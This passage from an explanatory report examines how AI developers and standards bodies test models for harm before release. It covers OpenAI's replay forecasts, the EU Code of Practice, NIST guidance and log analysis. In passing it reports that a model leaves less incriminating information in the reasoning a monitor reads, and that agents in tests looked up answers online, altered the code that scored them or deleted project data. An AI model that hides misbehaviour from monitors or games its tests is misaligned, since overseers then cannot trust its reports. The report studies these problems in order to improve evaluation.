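OpenAI supplied the models, the conversations, the judges and the measured rates, and nobody outside the company can check the private part of the work. There seem to be no independent replications so far. The nearest parallel is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. According to the paper, the value of simulation lies in helping developers make decisions, "not in perfectly reproducing production", and Nubank still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

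The check after release also doesn't test the scoring gap. Suppose the judge misses half of all cases of hate, both in the replay and in real use. The forecast could then match the measured rate while both were half the true rate. The researchers say they validated their judges, but a good forecast doesn't add evidence that the judges are right.

Changes to the measurement procedure can affect a forecast more than changes to the model. In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would count as harassment. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant change from GPT-5.5 in that category. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how OpenAI measured harassment. OpenAI also said that changes to its pipeline had made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. This check is the method's most distinctive step, and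 it could not be done fairly for the next release after GPT-5.4, so the main blinded evidence still comes from one model.

A judge that reads the model's reasoning may also become less reliable as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the judge relied on that reasoning, as it did for Sol, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that was harder to detect. Astra also did better on other alignment tests in the card, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

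### What a replay can establish

A replay can reveal new kinds of failure that no one has thought of. Calculator hacking was the only significant new failure in ChatGPT over the period studied, and the researchers say their audit would have found it in GPT-5.1 before release. This evidence covers only one fairly common failure, found in retrospect. A failure in a replay shows what the model can do in a real user's conversation, unless missing names or broken tools caused it.

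Comparisons between models are more reliable than the estimated rates themselves. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared two replays of the same conversations, one with the old model and one with the new, so that any error affecting both models equally would cancel. The results on whether rates would rise or fall in earlier releases appear to be based on the same kind of comparison. Such comparisons can still get the direction wrong. For GPT-5.2, the replays indicated that sexual content would fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

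The forecasts estimate rates and are not upper limits. For GPT-5.4, the real rate was higher than the forecast in 12 of the 20 categories. Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered the real rate in every category except calculator hacking, but nobody could have known in advance to use four. The results support a claim such as "about 10 to 25 hateful replies per 100,000, as this judge counts them, in this part of ChatGPT's traffic" only if the developer also says how often such ranges have been wrong before.

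The method is of little use for very rare harms. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Even this approach would miss a failure that depends on a new tool, because no old conversation contains a request to use it.

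## What evaluation standards ask of test conditions

OpenAI chose to compare its forecasts with the rates it measured after release. None of the standards and recommendations below clearly requires a developer to do that, or to run a paired test under the product's own processing. They mostly call for disclosure of what the test involved and how it differs from real use.

### The EU Code of Practice

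Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help companies comply, and its Safety and Security chapter covers these models. The chairs of the drafting groups assumed that the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

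The Act binds these companies whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but isn't conclusive evidence that it does.

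The chapter also covers only some harms. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A test of whether a chatbot misreads medicine labels would probably fall outside the chapter unless the company had identified such errors as a systemic risk.

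Signatories to the Code promise that their evaluations of the risks it covers will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) used the same three headings two months earlier. In the Code, external validity means that an evaluation is calibrated well enough for its results to indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Signatories may show this by, for example, documenting the test environment, how varied it is and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context".

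The definition is demanding, but the suggested evidence is only a description. A company could truthfully report that its test images were a quarter the width of users' images, and a reader still wouldn't know whether this changed the harm rate. The nearest thing to a paired test is an example given for internal validity, re-running evaluations "under different conditions and in different environments", but those conditions don't have to include the product's own processing.

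An appendix on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, sets a firmer requirement. Signatories must at least "match the expected use context", for instance by giving the model equivalent scaffolds or tools. The appendix doesn't mention image resizing or answer templates, but it seems fair to count both as part of that context, because signatories also recognise that risk assessment should consider the software a model may be built into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

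Before release, signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models. The report describes how they ran and scored the evaluations, and compares scores across test settings. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the samples show what the model received, five are enough to reveal a problem that affects every item, such as unreadable images, but a problem that affects one item in ten has only a 41% chance of appearing among them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public gets at most a summary of the report.

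After release, signatories monitor the model, using suggested methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They must update their report if they learn of developments that "materially undermine the external validity" of their evaluations. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin, which may reflect uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Companies can only know that accuracy by comparing earlier assessments with what happened later. These provisions therefore give them good reason to check forecasts against outcomes, but don't explicitly require this.

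### NIST AI 800-2

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is preliminary and voluntary, and NIST took comments until 31 March. The practices are mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents.

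The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. Prompts and settings presumably come under the second part and their disclosure under the third. The announcement doesn't list the details evaluators should report, and it doesn't mention paired tests under deployed processing or checks after release. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and it asked commenters when other methods would be more useful.

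NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists AI 800-2 among several documents with more detail on evaluating agents, including how to design scaffolds and configure the isolated test environment. NAAIMES's own guidance on automated evaluations doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still draw too strong a conclusion about real use.

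Older NIST guidance deals with validity more directly. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework distinguishes construct, internal and external validity. It also recommends that organisations document their assumptions and respond when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. The playbook is also voluntary, and its recommendations are closer to checking how people use a system than to comparing harm rates.

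### Anthropic's recommendations

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for designing safety evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic warned that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and on the order of the answer options, which fits the evidence on answer formats from Gringras and others. It recommended documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results, reporting statistical uncertainty, and checking model judges against human experts.

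Anthropic also recommended testing whole conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In one example reported by Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. A second model plays the user and reacts to each reply. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

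Testing with a simulated user is more realistic than a single prompt for users who keep asking, but the failure rate depends on the length of the conversation. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing at each reply, it would fail at least once in about 18% of ten-reply conversations. An evaluator should therefore report the number of replies as well as the failure rate. The simulated user may also push harder than real users do, or give up sooner, so a gap between test users and real users remains.

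According to Business Standard, Anthropic distinguishes observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether an intervention changed its behaviour. A paired test of image size would be causal in this sense. But the recommendations in Ryan's account don't include a paired test under the processing used in deployment, or a comparison with behaviour after release.

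### Reading agents' logs

A score usually records only whether an agent completed the task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also study the logs, which record what the agent received, what it did at each step and how the grader determined the score. Gringras similarly recorded what each worker in the map-reduce scaffold received, which revealed the missing answer options.

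Logs can show that a score is too high or too low. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which some agents found the answers online and others altered the code that scored them. In other tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. τ-Bench Airline tests how well agents serve an airline's simulated customers. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in its tasks had led it to understate by nearly half how often leading agents succeed in all five attempts.

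Logs can also show harm that a pass rate does not. If one agent fails a programming task because of a small syntax error and another fails because it deleted a whole branch of the project, both get the same score.

Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to decide first what they are trying to establish, because the burden of proof depends on it. Logs can support an existence claim well. For example, a few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases. Estimating how often this happens in use would still require representative tasks, which test logs can't supply.

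Evaluators also cannot always log everything a model receives. Kirgis and colleagues note that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add part of the input, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent received. If a company resizes images on its own servers, an outside evaluator's log contains the image the evaluator sent, which may be larger than the one that reached the model. Vohra and Xu partly solved this problem by comparing predicted sizes with the token counts the services reported.

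### An invented report on shrunken images

Suppose an outside laboratory photographs 400 pages of notes, each with a request for help in making a dangerous chemical. To save money, it shrinks every photograph to 1,000 pixels on the longer side, although the product's limit is 2,576. The model gives useful help with 8 of the requests, and the laboratory reports that the model "helps with 2% of such requests". The table shows what the laboratory would have to add under each approach.

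| Approach | Disclosure of input processing | Paired test at the product's size | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Both image sizes, and five random samples | Not explicitly, but matching expected use implies a run at the product's size | No direct comparison, but the company monitors the model and updates its report if the result no longer holds |
| NIST AI 800-2, as announced | A report on the results, with no specific details listed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
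| Anthropic, as Ryan reports | The test configuration, including image size | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Log analysis | The image and instructions that reached the model, where the evaluator can record them | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

Under the Code, the model's provider would be responsible for these additions, because the laboratory isn't a signatory. The Code would also affect how the photographs are sent. Signatories have to match the skill of likely misusers, and someone seeking dangerous help could crop a page into pieces to keep the small print readable. A test for this risk should probably include cropped pages as well as whole ones.

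Anthropic's recommendations would add an interval of roughly 1% to 4% around the 2%, a human check of the judge, some follow-up messages, and harmless pages to test whether the model refuses those too.

The logs might change the conclusion most. Suppose they show that the model called the writing unreadable in 150 of its 392 safe answers. Those answers are little evidence of whether it would refuse a request it could read. Leaving them out gives 8 harmful answers to 250 pages, or 3.2%, but this isn't a corrected rate, because the pages with smaller writing may contain different requests. To get a corrected rate, the laboratory would have to resend the unreadable pages at the product's size.

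### What the extra checks cost

Paired tests and checks after release take time and need data that outsiders don't have. Signatories to the Code treat 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, and running every test twice could use up much of that time. Outside evaluators may not know how a product processes its inputs, and they can't read its users' conversations. Public conversations are only a partial substitute, as the WildChat replays showed.

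Disclosure, however, takes almost no effort. The laboratory can say in one sentence that it shrank its images to 1,000 pixels. The company can publish its image limits, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for developers.

A small paired test also takes little work. The laboratory could choose 100 of its 400 pages at random and send them again at the product's size. It already has answers for the shrunken versions, so it needs only 100 new ones. Suppose 8 pages change from a safe answer to a harmful one, and 1 changes the other way. Harmful answers in the sample then rise from 2 to 9, so the estimated processing gap is about 7 percentage points. If image size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur only about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, roughly 1 to 13 points, but the reported 2% is clearly a poor estimate for the product.

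For rare harms, a small paired test can expose a large processing gap but can't show that there is none. If none of the 100 pages changed from safe to harmful, the true share that would change could still be as high as 3%, which is more than the whole rate in the original report. To rule out a gap of half a percentage point, the laboratory would need about 600 pages with no such change.

Paired tests don't replace the check after release, because they use the laboratory's pages rather than the ones people send. Only the company can do that check in full. Signatories to the Code have already agreed to monitor their models, so the main extra work would be to score real use by the same rule as the test. They could then publish the two rates side by side without releasing anyone's conversations.
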